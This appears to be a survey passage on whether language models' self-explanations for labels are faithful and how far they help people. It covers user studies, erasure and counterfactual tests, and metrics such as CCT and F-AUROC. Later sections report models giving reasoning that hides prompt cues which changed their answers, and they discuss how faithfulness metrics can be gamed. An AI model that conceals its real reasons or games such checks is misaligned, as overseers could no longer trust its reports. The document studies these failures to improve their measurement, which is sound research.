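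The LSAT result is the strongest evidence in favour of explanations. People who saw explanations reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer, and were the only group to beat the model's 60%. They still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. On visual puzzles, the same researchers found no such benefit. The accuracy of 27 participants rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy barely changed, at 48.8%.

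One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. Someone who doesn't know the population of Brazil cannot check an explanation that quotes it. Judging whether one sentence entails another is more like the LSAT in this respect, so explanations might help there too. But this can't be the whole reason, because expert-written explanations for the same LSAT questions raised accuracy only to 55.5%. The groups were also small. The paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and error correction, so one of the two may be a copying mistake.

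The experiment closest to ordinary classification found no gain in accuracy from explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a threshold. Everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters of them also saw an explanation. A neutrally worded explanation made people follow the prediction significantly more often, but did not make them significantly more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones. Readers could not have verified the reasoning, since nobody can deduce from a student's study time and absences whether he passed.

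More persuasive wording didn't help either. Marusich and colleagues expected it to raise reliance and lower accuracy, but the most extreme version, which was full of exaggeration, did neither and mainly slowed people down. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that people may also follow a wrong prediction for reasons other than the explanation, either by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the decision.

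The harm from extra trust in wrong labels depends on how often the model is right. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised people's accuracy by 11.0 points when the model's answer was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If these effects held at other levels of model accuracy, explanations would help people make more correct decisions overall whenever the model was right more than about 30% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they would raise people's accuracy from 62.7% to 72.1%, but people would reach 90% by accepting every answer. People check such a model's labels to catch the 10% that are wrong, and explanations made wrong answers harder to catch in this experiment.

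### Longer explanations and confidence

People may also trust an explanation more because it is longer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 participants read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate the probability that the answer was right. The researchers used the AUC to measure how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if someone gives two right answers 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.8 and 0.5, the right answer has the higher estimate in three of the four possible pairs. The AUC is then 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

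People reached about 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' usual explanations, while the models' internal probabilities for the same answers reached 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

Asking for as few words as possible cut GPT-3.5's explanations from a median of 115 words to 34. Across the three models, people were more confident after reading the long versions, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a statement that gave no explanation, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Dialogue tuning may make this worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that chat models explain themselves unasked because people prefer detailed answers and the models learn from preference data to give them.

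### Sources, contradictions and arguments on both sides

Kim and colleagues tested links to sources as a remedy. With sources and no explanation, people were right 73.4% of the time when the model was right and 31.8% when it was wrong, up from 67.2% and 21.8% with the answer alone. With both sources and an explanation, the figures were 79.9% and 23.1%, so adding the explanation removed most of the benefit on wrong answers. Si and colleagues similarly found that people who read Wikipedia passages without ChatGPT's verdict were right on 54% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, while people who also saw its explanation were right on 43%. These groups had only 16 people each.

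Sources help only if people read them, and 189 of the 308 participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, those who clicked were right more often than those who didn't (37.0% against 24.2%), though people who click may be more careful anyway. The links in the experiment were genuine and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of links that chat models supply. Reading also takes time. Si and colleagues' participants needed 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and 1.0 minute with explanations.

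Contradictions within an explanation can help people notice that an answer is wrong. In its explanation for the Brazil question, Theta answered "yes", then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. People rejected wrong answers 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 16.7% when it didn't. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had contradictions, so their questions may have been easier. However, Si and colleagues' participants also mentioned contradictions in about 41% of the cases where they correctly overruled an explanation. Software could highlight contradictions for readers, but this wouldn't help when a model writes consistent explanations for its wrong labels.

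Another remedy is to have the model argue both for and against an answer, as Si and colleagues did, showing people both arguments without a verdict. People's accuracy rose from 35% with the ordinary explanation to 56% on claims ChatGPT had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims it had got right. At these rates, showing both arguments improves overall accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. The arguments themselves can also be misleading. Asked to support a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, ChatGPT wrote that he ranks third in career wins, when he ranks fifth.

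Palod and colleagues got a better result by showing the model's answer together with both arguments. People accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% when they saw only the answer. No other kind of explanation in the study clearly improved both figures, though the difference on wrong answers is again small, at about seven judgements per hundred.

Explanations could also state how sure the model is. Steyvers and colleagues had models write versions that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They then kept only participants' estimates of how likely the model was to be right for versions whose wording matched the model's internal probability. These estimates separated right answers from wrong ones better than estimates based on the usual explanations. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions,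 but these were no more accurate. A developer using an open-weight model can read the label's probability directly and add such wording, if the probability is a reasonable guide to accuracy.

Showing the probabilities as numbers has had mixed results. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes when they saw its probabilities and 16.2% when they saw an explanation, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. On the LSAT questions, overall accuracy was 47.0% with probabilities, about the same as with the answer alone. *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews other attempts and reports that simple, permanent disclaimers can be effective. Marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer also makes people rely less on wrong answers, but it often takes more of their time and doesn't reliably help them decide when to trust the model.

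## When the model points to the words behind a label, is it right?

Free-text reasons are hard to check, but anyone can test highlights and counterfactual edits by running the model again. If a model labels "The plot drags, but the acting saves it" positive and highlights "acting" and "saves", removing those two words should affect the label. If it offers "The plot drags, and the acting sinks it" as a negative version, it should label that version negative.

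### Agreement with human highlights

Comparing the model's highlights with words that people marked doesn't require a second run. Suppose a person marks "acting" and "saves" in the eight-word review, and the model picks "plot", "drags", "acting" and "saves". Precision is 2 of 4, or 0.5, because the person marked half of the model's words. Recall is 2 of 2, or 1, because the model picked both of the person's words. F1 is 0.67. Some studies instead use intersection over union, which divides the number of words both marked by the number either marked, giving 2 of 4, or 0.5.

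A model can get a fair F1 score without choosing anything. If it highlighted all eight words, its precision would be 0.25, its recall 1 and its F1 0.40. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words on which the model and the person agree, counting both marked and unmarked words, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In the first example they agree on six of eight words, so $p_o$ is 0.75. The person marked a quarter of the words and the model marked half, so $p_e$ is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.5. This gives a kappa of 0.5. For the model that highlights everything, kappa is 0.

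*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) used kappa to measure agreement between the words people highlighted and those highlighted by four open-weight models (Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B). The texts were two sets of about 250 film-review sentences, one of them also in Danish and Italian, and 989 news articles that annotators had checked for signs of forced labour. Each model first labelled a text, then picked out words only if its label was correct.

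In early trials, the models highlighted about 80% of the words in a film review, while people had marked about 30%. The researchers then told the models to pick no more words in each sentence than people had marked. This limit makes the comparison possible, but it also gives the models part of the answer, the number of words people marked.

On the English reviews, agreement (kappa) was 0.53 to 0.60 for three of the models and 0.32 to 0.35 for Mixtral. Llama 3.1 also stayed above 0.5 in Danish and Italian. Agreement was lower on the news articles and varied by label. For physical and sexual violence, where words like "harassment" are easy to spot, kappa ranged from 0.24 to 0.44. For abuse of vulnerability, a vaguer category, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.16. Llama 3.1 highlighted 23% of the words for that label, while people marked 5%.

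High agreement with human judgement makes a highlight plausible, but not necessarily faithful. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The models' highlights largely matched human judgement but did not fully reflect how the models decided. The paper describes a highlight as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

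### Removing the highlighted words

An erasure check removes the words a model highlighted to see whether its label changes, or keeps only those words to see whether the label stays the same. Researchers had long used such checks on explanations from separate algorithms. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues adapted them to the explanations that chat models give for their own predictions, testing Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral.

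In one test, a model labeled a text and highlighted the words it needed for the label. Those words were then replaced with "REDACTED", and the model was asked for the label again, with "unknown" as a possible answer. The highlight passed if the model could no longer classify the text. The second request came in a new conversation because a model that could still see the first one might change its answer just to be consistent with its highlight.

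The tests covered film reviews, two sets of questions about short stories, and sentence pairs. Mistral 7B was far better than the other models at highlighting the important words in film reviews. Llama 2 70B did well only on the sentence pairs and on simple questions about where somebody is. When the models themselves blanked out the important words, Falcon 40B did best on film reviews and on the harder set of stories. Rewording the prompts made little difference to Llama 2 70B, so one badly worded prompt probably didn't cause its failures. None of these models, which are all old, was reliable on every task, and that matters more than how they ranked.

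Part of the variation may come from the texts. The answer to a question about where somebody is depends on two words, the person and the place. A long film review may contain a dozen signs of the writer's opinion, and removing four of them leaves enough to determine the sentiment. The highlight then fails the check even if all four words contributed to the label. That is fair here because the prompt asked for words without which the sentiment could not be determined, but it would be unfair if the prompt had asked only for influential words.

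Passing an erasure check doesn't prove that a model has access to its own decision process, either. Brandl and Eberle masked, in turn, the words the model had picked, the words people had marked, and the words chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation. The last method works backwards through the network from the label's logit and gives each input token a share of the responsibility for it. The probability of the correct label fell by broadly similar amounts for all three sets.

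Self-explanations did about as well as relevance propagation, a method that examines the network, and looked more sensible to people. Brandl and Eberle count this in their favour. However, the words chosen by human annotators, who knew nothing about these models, also did about as well. A model could therefore do as well by highlighting words that usually signal an opinion, without any access to how it chose the label. The comparison with relevance propagation is also weaker than it looks, because that method often gave the most weight to tokens in the instructions rather than in the text.

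### Measuring the drop in probability

Researchers who can read the label's probability can also measure how far it falls. For an input $x$, a label $y$ and a set of highlighted words $h$, two common measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } h)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid h)$$

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for the full film review, 0.55 without "acting" and "saves", and 0.85 for those two words alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the words, 0.40, and sufficiency is the drop from keeping only them, 0.10. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because a small drop from keeping only the words means they were nearly enough by themselves.

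*Can LLMs Faithfully Explain Themselves in Low-Resource Languages?* (Mehrazar, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) used both measures on 300 Persian texts, each labelled with one of six emotions. The models named five words as the most influential, either before or after choosing the label. Because the models were overconfident, the researchers divided the logits by a constant before applying softmax. They chose the constant on 210 other texts so that confidence matched accuracy. The first two columns of figures give drops in probability in percentage points, and the last two give the share of labels that changed.

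| Model and order | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Changed without the words | Changed with only the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, predict-then-explain | 8.0 | 7.8 | 30.3% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, explain-then-predict | 12.2 | 18.6 | 27.0% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, predict-then-explain | 18.8 | 12.7 | 39.7% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, explain-then-predict | 28.8 | 22.1 | 48.3% | 30.0% |
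| GPT-4o, predict-then-explain | 27.4 | 8.1 | 38.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o, explain-then-predict | 22.8 | 24.8 | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, predict-then-explain | 17.8 | −1.6 | 53.3% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo, explain-then-predict | 24.4 | 24.6 | 43.0% | 37.7% |

Llama kept its label about 70% of the time when the five words it had called most influential were removed. Mehrazar and colleagues conclude that highlights are more faithful when the label comes first. Results from all four models support this when the models see only the highlighted words. But three of the four show the opposite on comprehensiveness, which measures how much a prediction changes when the highlighted words are removed.

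Correcting for overconfidence cut Llama's comprehensiveness in the predict-then-explain order from 27.1 to 8.0, but the share of changed labels stayed the same, because dividing all the logits by one constant doesn't change which is highest. Drops in probability from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both made the same correction.

Twenty-five native speakers did the same task. Removing the five words they chose changed the label in 53.3% of cases, as often as for the best model. This figure probably overstates how much people relied on those words, because different people labelled the full and the altered texts, and some of the label changes must reflect ordinary disagreement about emotions. The models agreed with one another on more than half of the words but agreed less with people. In the examples the researchers examined, people chose emotional or colloquial words, while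 the models chose emotionally neutral words that were central to the meaning.

### Is a text with missing words a fair test?

Deleting words can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training, such as "The plot drags, but the it." If the label changes, the model may have reacted to the broken sentence rather than to the loss of "acting" and "saves". Tests that keep only the highlighted words have the same problem, since a bare list of five words is not normal text.

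Madsen and colleagues tried to avoid this by marking each gap and explaining the marker in the prompt. Llama 2 70B labelled texts about as accurately with that explanation as without it. Madsen and colleagues also point to redactions, where the model itself writes the text with the gaps. They argue that such text must be normal for the model because the model produced it. Llama 2 70B's results with redactions were nearly the same as with highlights.

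This reply is only partly convincing. A model can write a strange text on request and still classify it badly in a new conversation. The two kinds of explanation also use the same marker, so similar results could mean both have the same problem.

A comparison with random deletion addresses the objection more directly. Brandl and Eberle also removed random words, as many as people had marked. Random gaps make a text about as unnatural as deliberate ones, so any extra fall in probability from removing the marked words should come from the words themselves. The control is imperfect because deleting "the" damages a sentence less than deleting a verb.

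Researchers can also avoid leaving gaps in the text. Some add a word to the input and check whether a free-text explanation mentions it. Others replace words so that the text still reads normally. Counterfactual edits are of this second kind, and the model writes the replacement.

### Edits meant to flip the label

An edit is valid if the model gives the new text the intended label in a new conversation. In tests by Madsen and colleagues, Llama 2 and Mistral consistently wrote valid edits only for film reviews, and Falcon didn't do well on any task. The researchers used only texts that the model had labelled correctly. Otherwise, a model that had labelled a positive review negative could have passed by returning it unchanged when asked for a negative version.

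Validity alone is a weak requirement. One reviewer complained that a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly seemed to be set in America, gave its hero an Irish accent and was the worst he had seen in a long time. Asked to make the review positive with as few edits as possible, Llama 2 70B rewrote nearly all of it. In the new version, the American look added to the atmosphere and the film was a must-see. The model labelled this version positive, so the edit counted as faithful. But it showed only that Llama 2 labels an enthusiastic review positive, not which complaint had made the original negative.

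Measuring whether an edit is larger than necessary requires knowing the smallest edit that would change the label, but a film review can be rewritten in too many ways to check them all. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using short descriptions built from tables. In one task, the model read a person's age and level of education and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education gave 1,920 possible people. The researchers had each model label all of them, so they knew exactly where its label changed. The other two tasks covered house prices (1,600 combinations) and heart disease (1,936).

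They measured the size of an edit by Gower's distance. For numerical features, it is the average change as a share of each feature's range:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{|z_j - z'_j|}{\text{range}_j}$$

Here $z$ is the original, $z'$ the edited version and $n$ the number of features. The excess distance is the size of the model's edit minus that of the smallest edit that would flip the label. Suppose the smallest edit that would flip a model's prediction for a 30-year-old raises the age to 34 and leaves education unchanged. Ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79, so that edit has a distance of 4/79 divided by 2, or 0.025. If the model changes the age to 50, the distance is 0.127 and the excess about 0.10.

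The study covered four open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and two smaller models trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs) and three proprietary ones. When the prompt asked only for an edit that would flip the label, an average of 97.1% of each model's edits on the income task were valid, but they were often much larger than needed. The edits from OpenAI's o3 flipped its label every time, with an average excess of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, o3 chose the largest house possible, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases.

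When the prompt asked for the smallest edit that would work, average validity on the income task fell to 36.3%. On house prices, Llama 3.3 70B's validity fell from 100% to 15.2%. Most edits were too small to change the label, but those that did change it were close to the smallest possible. Across all models and tasks, 14.9% of the edits matched the smallest one exactly, compared with 2.9% under the first prompt, and no model's exact-match rate exceeded 32% on any task.

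An edit that fails to change the label is worse than one that is larger than necessary, because it makes the explanation false. Suppose a model labels a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high-risk and explains that the label would have been low-risk at 110. If the model still predicts "high-risk" at 110, a clinician who believed the explanation would be wrong about what the prediction depends on.

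Mayne and colleagues checked several possible causes of these failures. Unstable labels were not the main cause, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Trouble applying the distance measure can explain only some failures. Llama picked the nearest of four options 72% of the time, but the two models trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs did so about 99% of the time and still wrote poor edits.

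The larger of those two models writes out its reasoning, and the researchers read 30 of its traces. The model compared candidate edits and computed their distances correctly, but it never tried to predict how it would label them. It often wrote as if another model had made the prediction. Telling it to predict its own label for each candidate raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the model fails at this because training doesn't reward it for predicting its own behaviour in another conversation.

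The tasks are artificial, with two to four features each. Real texts can be edited in many more ways, which probably makes small, valid edits harder to find, though words with an obvious opposite, such as "saves" and "sinks", may make a film review easier to edit than an age. The excess distance leaves out failed edits, so it can't show whether they missed by one year or by twenty.

### Checking the model's suggestions

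Since one more run shows whether an edit works, a developer can discard the ones that don't. Randl and colleagues also found that edits often failed to change the label, and proposed sampling several at a high temperature, which makes the outputs more varied, and keeping one that passes. They give a formula for the number of tries needed. In the simplest case, where each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one valid edit in $n$ tries is

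$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.4 and the tries are independent, six tries give a 95% chance. Real tries are not fully independent, because a model that misjudges a text once is likely to misjudge it again.

On average, the method was 16 times faster than SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by running the model on many versions of the text with different words missing. An edit that survives testing shows how the model behaves, however it was produced, but it can still be much larger than necessary.

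In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) combined self-explanations with a more systematic search. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, for example whether listings for a "Nikon D850" and a "Nikon D750" are for the same camera. They tested the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B and two proprietary models, ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on ten datasets. Each model gave its answer, an importance score for each word or field, and an edit that should reverse the answer.

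To test the scores, the researchers removed the top 10% of words, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measured the F1 of the model's answers each time. If the scores rank the most important words first, F1 should drop sharply early on, making the area under the curve small. They compared the self-explanations with CERTA, a search method that copies values from other records into one record in the pair until the answer changes. The table gives word-level averages for Llama 3.1 8B.

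| Source of the explanation | Area under the curve (lower is better) | Edits that flipped the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples in the prompt | 0.29 | 62% |
| Llama, reasoning step by step | 0.21 | 65% |
| Llama, ten examples in the prompt | 0.20 | 71% |
| CERTA | 0.04 | 100% |
| Ellmer, using CERTA | 0.06 | 100% |

CERTA's perfect score for edits is expected because it tests edits on the model before returning one. The paper repeats some columns of figures for different models or levels of detail, probably by mistake, so the large gap between self-explanations and search is more trustworthy than any single number.

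A model's explanations of the same answer were often inconsistent. At most 5% of the words that Llama changed in its edits were among those it had scored as most important. The share was only 8% for CERTA, however, so part of the mismatch comes from having many words to choose from. Llama's ranking of the fields was also almost unrelated to its ranking of the words inside them. Its scores were about as faithful when its answer was wrong as when it was right, which is encouraging for anyone checking its mistakes. Claude's scores were much less faithful for wrong answers, unless its prompt contained examples.

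Search takes a lot of computation because every altered record needs another run of the model. The paper's own method, Ellmer, has the model explain its answer under three different prompts and keeps the words that come up most often among the top-scoring ones, normally five. CERTA or another search method then tries changing only those words. The results were nearly as good as those of a full search. The paper reports computational savings of up to tenfold in its summary and ten- to a hundredfold in its results.

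This works only if at least some of the words a model names affect its answers. Llama's explanations were unreliable on their own, but they usually included some words that mattered, and a few extra runs were enough to identify them.

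## Do written explanations mention what changed the label?

Erasure checks need a list of words to remove, and a free-text reason such as "The acting makes up for the slow plot" doesn't supply one. Researchers instead test such reasons by changing the input themselves. If the change alters the label, they check whether the new explanation mentions it.

### Inserting a word

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the counterfactual test (CT). The model labels a text and explains the label. The researcher then inserts a word and has the model label and explain the new text in a fresh conversation. If the label changes, the word made a difference, so the new explanation counts as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the word. If the label stays the same, the explanation cannot fail the test.

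The explanation in the "greyish" building case failed because it didn't mention the word that changed the label. Siegel and colleagues (2025) pair this case with another from e-SNLI, which the same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, passed. The first sentence describes a teacher in a museum who warns her students about their behaviour and asks them to be quiet. The second says that she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 100.0%. When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", it gave "contradiction" a probability of 97.2%. It explained that telling students to be quiet "contradicts the idea of them exultantly enjoying the field trip".

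Atanasova and colleagues ran the test on small T5 models that they had trained to imitate human explanations. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and also trained a second model to find insertions that change the label. In one pair, the first text described a man in a black suit and the second was "A tall person in a suit." Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the label from "neutral" to "contradiction", which makes sense because the suit was black, but the explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the color. They found at least one unmentioned, label-changing insertion for up to 37% of the texts in e-SNLI and up to 59% in CoS-E. These figures depend on the search, since trying more words at more positions can raise them but not lower them.

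### Why repeating the input gets a perfect score

A model can always pass the counterfactual test by copying the whole input into its explanation. The copy contains the inserted word whether or not that word affected the label, so a reader can't learn from it why the model predicted that label.

This problem also occurs in practice. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 base models on e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. ComVE contains pairs of sentences in which one violates common sense, such as "He touched the moon." The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter model when it wrote the label before the explanation.

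| Dataset | Label-changing words that the explanation left out | Correlational test (CCT) |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for ECQA scored best of the three on the counterfactual test. But they were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned harmless insertions almost as often as important ones. The last column shows this using the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), which the researchers designed to give higher scores to explanations that mention important words more often than unimportant ones.

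The CCT first measures how far an insertion moves the model's probabilities, using the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the label probabilities before and after the insertion. Inserting "greyish" raised the probability of "entailment" from 0.2% to 93.8% and lowered that of "neutral" from 99.8% to 6.1%, a distance of 0.94. For "exultantly", the distance is 0.97. The CCT is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if not).

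Suppose a test consisted of these two insertions and two harmless ones with distances of 0.05 and 0.02. The model mentioned only "exultantly", so the correlation would be 0.60. If it had also mentioned "greyish", the correlation would be almost 1. If it had mentioned words regardless of their effect, the correlation over many insertions would be about 0.

Using probabilities also avoids an odd feature of the original test, which counts a change only when the predicted label changes. That test counts a rise in a label's probability from 49% to 51% but doesn't count a rise from 1% to 49%.

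Siegel and colleagues later defined gameability formally. A metric is $\alpha$-gameable if a model can score $\alpha$ even though its mentions are statistically independent of what affected its labels. The counterfactual test is 1-gameable, so such a model can get a perfect score. The CCT is at most 0-gameable, but subtler gaming is still possible. The inserted words are always adjectives and adverbs, so a model trained to score well might learn to mention only those. The researchers also warn that a model trained for both faithfulness and human approval could learn to be faithful except where people would disapprove of its real reasons.

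### Two measures that don't need probabilities

The phi-CCT, which Siegel and colleagues introduced in 2025, records only whether the label changed, so it also works for models that return only text. Suppose a researcher makes 100 insertions with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changed | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Label stayed the same | 24 | 56 | 80 |
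| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of label-changing words that the explanations mention, 14 of 20, or 0.70. This is also the score on the counterfactual test. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other words that they mention, 24 of 80, or 0.30. The phi-CCT is the correlation between the two yes-or-no variables:

$$\phi = \frac{14 \times 56 - 24 \times 6}{\sqrt{38 \times 62 \times 20 \times 80}} = \frac{640}{1942} \approx 0.33$$

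The numerator is the product of the two cells where the explanation correctly mentioned or omitted the word, minus the product of the other two. If the model mentioned 90% of the words in both rows, it would score 0.90 on the counterfactual test and 0 on the phi-CCT.

Correlations also depend on how many insertions change the label. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the label of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. At that frequency, the phi-CCT for the same true-positive rate of 0.70 and false-positive rate of 0.30 would fall from 0.33 to 0.10, although the explanations would be no worse. When label changes are rare, most mentions are false positives even if the false-positive rate is moderate, so the score tends to be higher for models that mention very little. A terse model with rates of 0.50 and 0.10 would score 0.15, compared with the first model's 0.10, though the gap between the two rates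 is the same for both models.

The second new measure, F-AUROC, removes this dependence. The researcher asks for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plots the two rates for each length, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. Longer explanations tend to mention more of everything, so their points lie further up and to the right. F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary of these points, joined to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). For a single point above the diagonal, it is

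$$\text{F-AUROC} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.70 - 0.30}{2} = 0.70$$

The F-AUROC equals the TPR here only because the TPR and FPR happen to add up to 1. The terse model's single point also gives an F-AUROC of 0.70. If one model could produce both kinds of explanation on request, its F-AUROC would be 0.74, because the boundary through both points encloses more area. A model that copies the input is at (1, 1) and scores 0.5, the lowest possible F-AUROC.

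### Results for 75 models

Siegel and colleagues applied the CT, the CCT and the phi-CCT to 34 pairs of open-weight base and tuned models. F-AUROC requires a model to follow instructions about length, so they computed it only for the tuned models and seven proprietary models. They describe the models as having 500 million to 72 billion parameters, although their list also includes a pair with 110 billion. For each model and setting, they tested 20,000 insertions per dataset. Random insertions often produce nonsense, so they had a language model rate how natural each result was and kept only the top 5%.

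Within each model family, larger models were more faithful. Larger Qwen 2.5 models mentioned more of the words that had changed the label at the same rate of unnecessary mentions. On every measure, faithfulness also rose with accuracy on the underlying task, and F-AUROC followed accuracy most closely. The phi-CCT, which leaves out the probabilities, accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT, compared with only 9% for the original counterfactual test, so leaving them out loses little when comparing models.

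Explanation length had a large effect on the correlations. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had higher CCT and phi-CCT scores when asked for concise explanations than when asked for comprehensive ones. A concise explanation leaves out more of the words that mattered, but it also leaves out more of the words that didn't, and the second effect counts for more in the correlations when few insertions change the label. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the model understood its decision better. Changing the length instructions mostly moved a model along its own curve, whereas changing the model's size shifted the whole curve.

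The trend with size is encouraging, but Siegel and colleagues offer an explanation that would make it less important. These tasks usually have one sensible way to reach the answer. A capable model uses it and has also learned to write reasons that people find sensible, so its explanation may match its decision without being a report of how it decided. If so, the two should stop matching when the model's actual reasons are ones people wouldn't expect or approve of. Inserting ordinary adjectives rarely creates such cases.

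### Cues planted in the prompt

Researchers can test whether a written explanation mentions what changed the label by giving the model a bad reason to choose a particular answer. *Lie to Me* describes how Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. The models' answers shifted toward the suggested options, but their written reasoning justified those answers on other grounds. The models were older ones, such as GPT-3.5, that didn't have the reinforcement learning later reasoning models received.

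Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the experiment with three reasoning models, using multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects from the MMLU collection. One question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a cue, the open-weight model QwQ-32B-Preview correctly chose "Mississippian". When the prompt included a line claiming that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam", the model could switch to that answer. A faithful response mentions that the model first favoured Mississippian but deferred to the professor, while an unfaithful one includes only the claim that the Hohokam were known for their mounds and crops.

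The researchers counted only questions on which the model switched to the suggested answer. A second model then judged whether the reasoning described the cue's influence. The table gives the share of switches where the reasoning did so. The last column gives the best result from any non-reasoning model.

| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (proprietary) | Best non-reasoning model |
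|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 59% | 68% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option, as in the worked examples | 17% | 25% | 35% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 34% | 47% | 2% |
| An earlier answer falsely shown as the model's own | 10% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The reasoning models disclosed most of these cues far more often than the others did, but they still left out the black square in at least 65% of cases. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", hardly any model of either kind mentioned that this had changed its answer. Telling the non-reasoning models to include all relevant factors didn't help significantly. Chua and Evans suggest that some influences may be more acceptable to mention than others. For example, a professor's opinion is a more respectable reason for an answer than a black square.

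A model whose explanations always named the cue as the reason would score 100% in this table, much like a model that copies its input in the counterfactual test. Chua and Evans therefore also counted explanations that named a cue that hadn't changed the answer. The reasoning models still scored higher on a measure that penalises both omissions and false mentions. Models also switched 1% to 5% of their answers for reasons unrelated to any cue, compared with about 10% to 30% when a cue was present, so some explanations counted as omissions may have been right to leave the cue out.

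Other studies give different rates for the same model. According to *Lie to Me*, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hints in 2025 and found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints that influenced it 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer explanations aren't necessarily more open. *Lie to Me* also cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints were tested.

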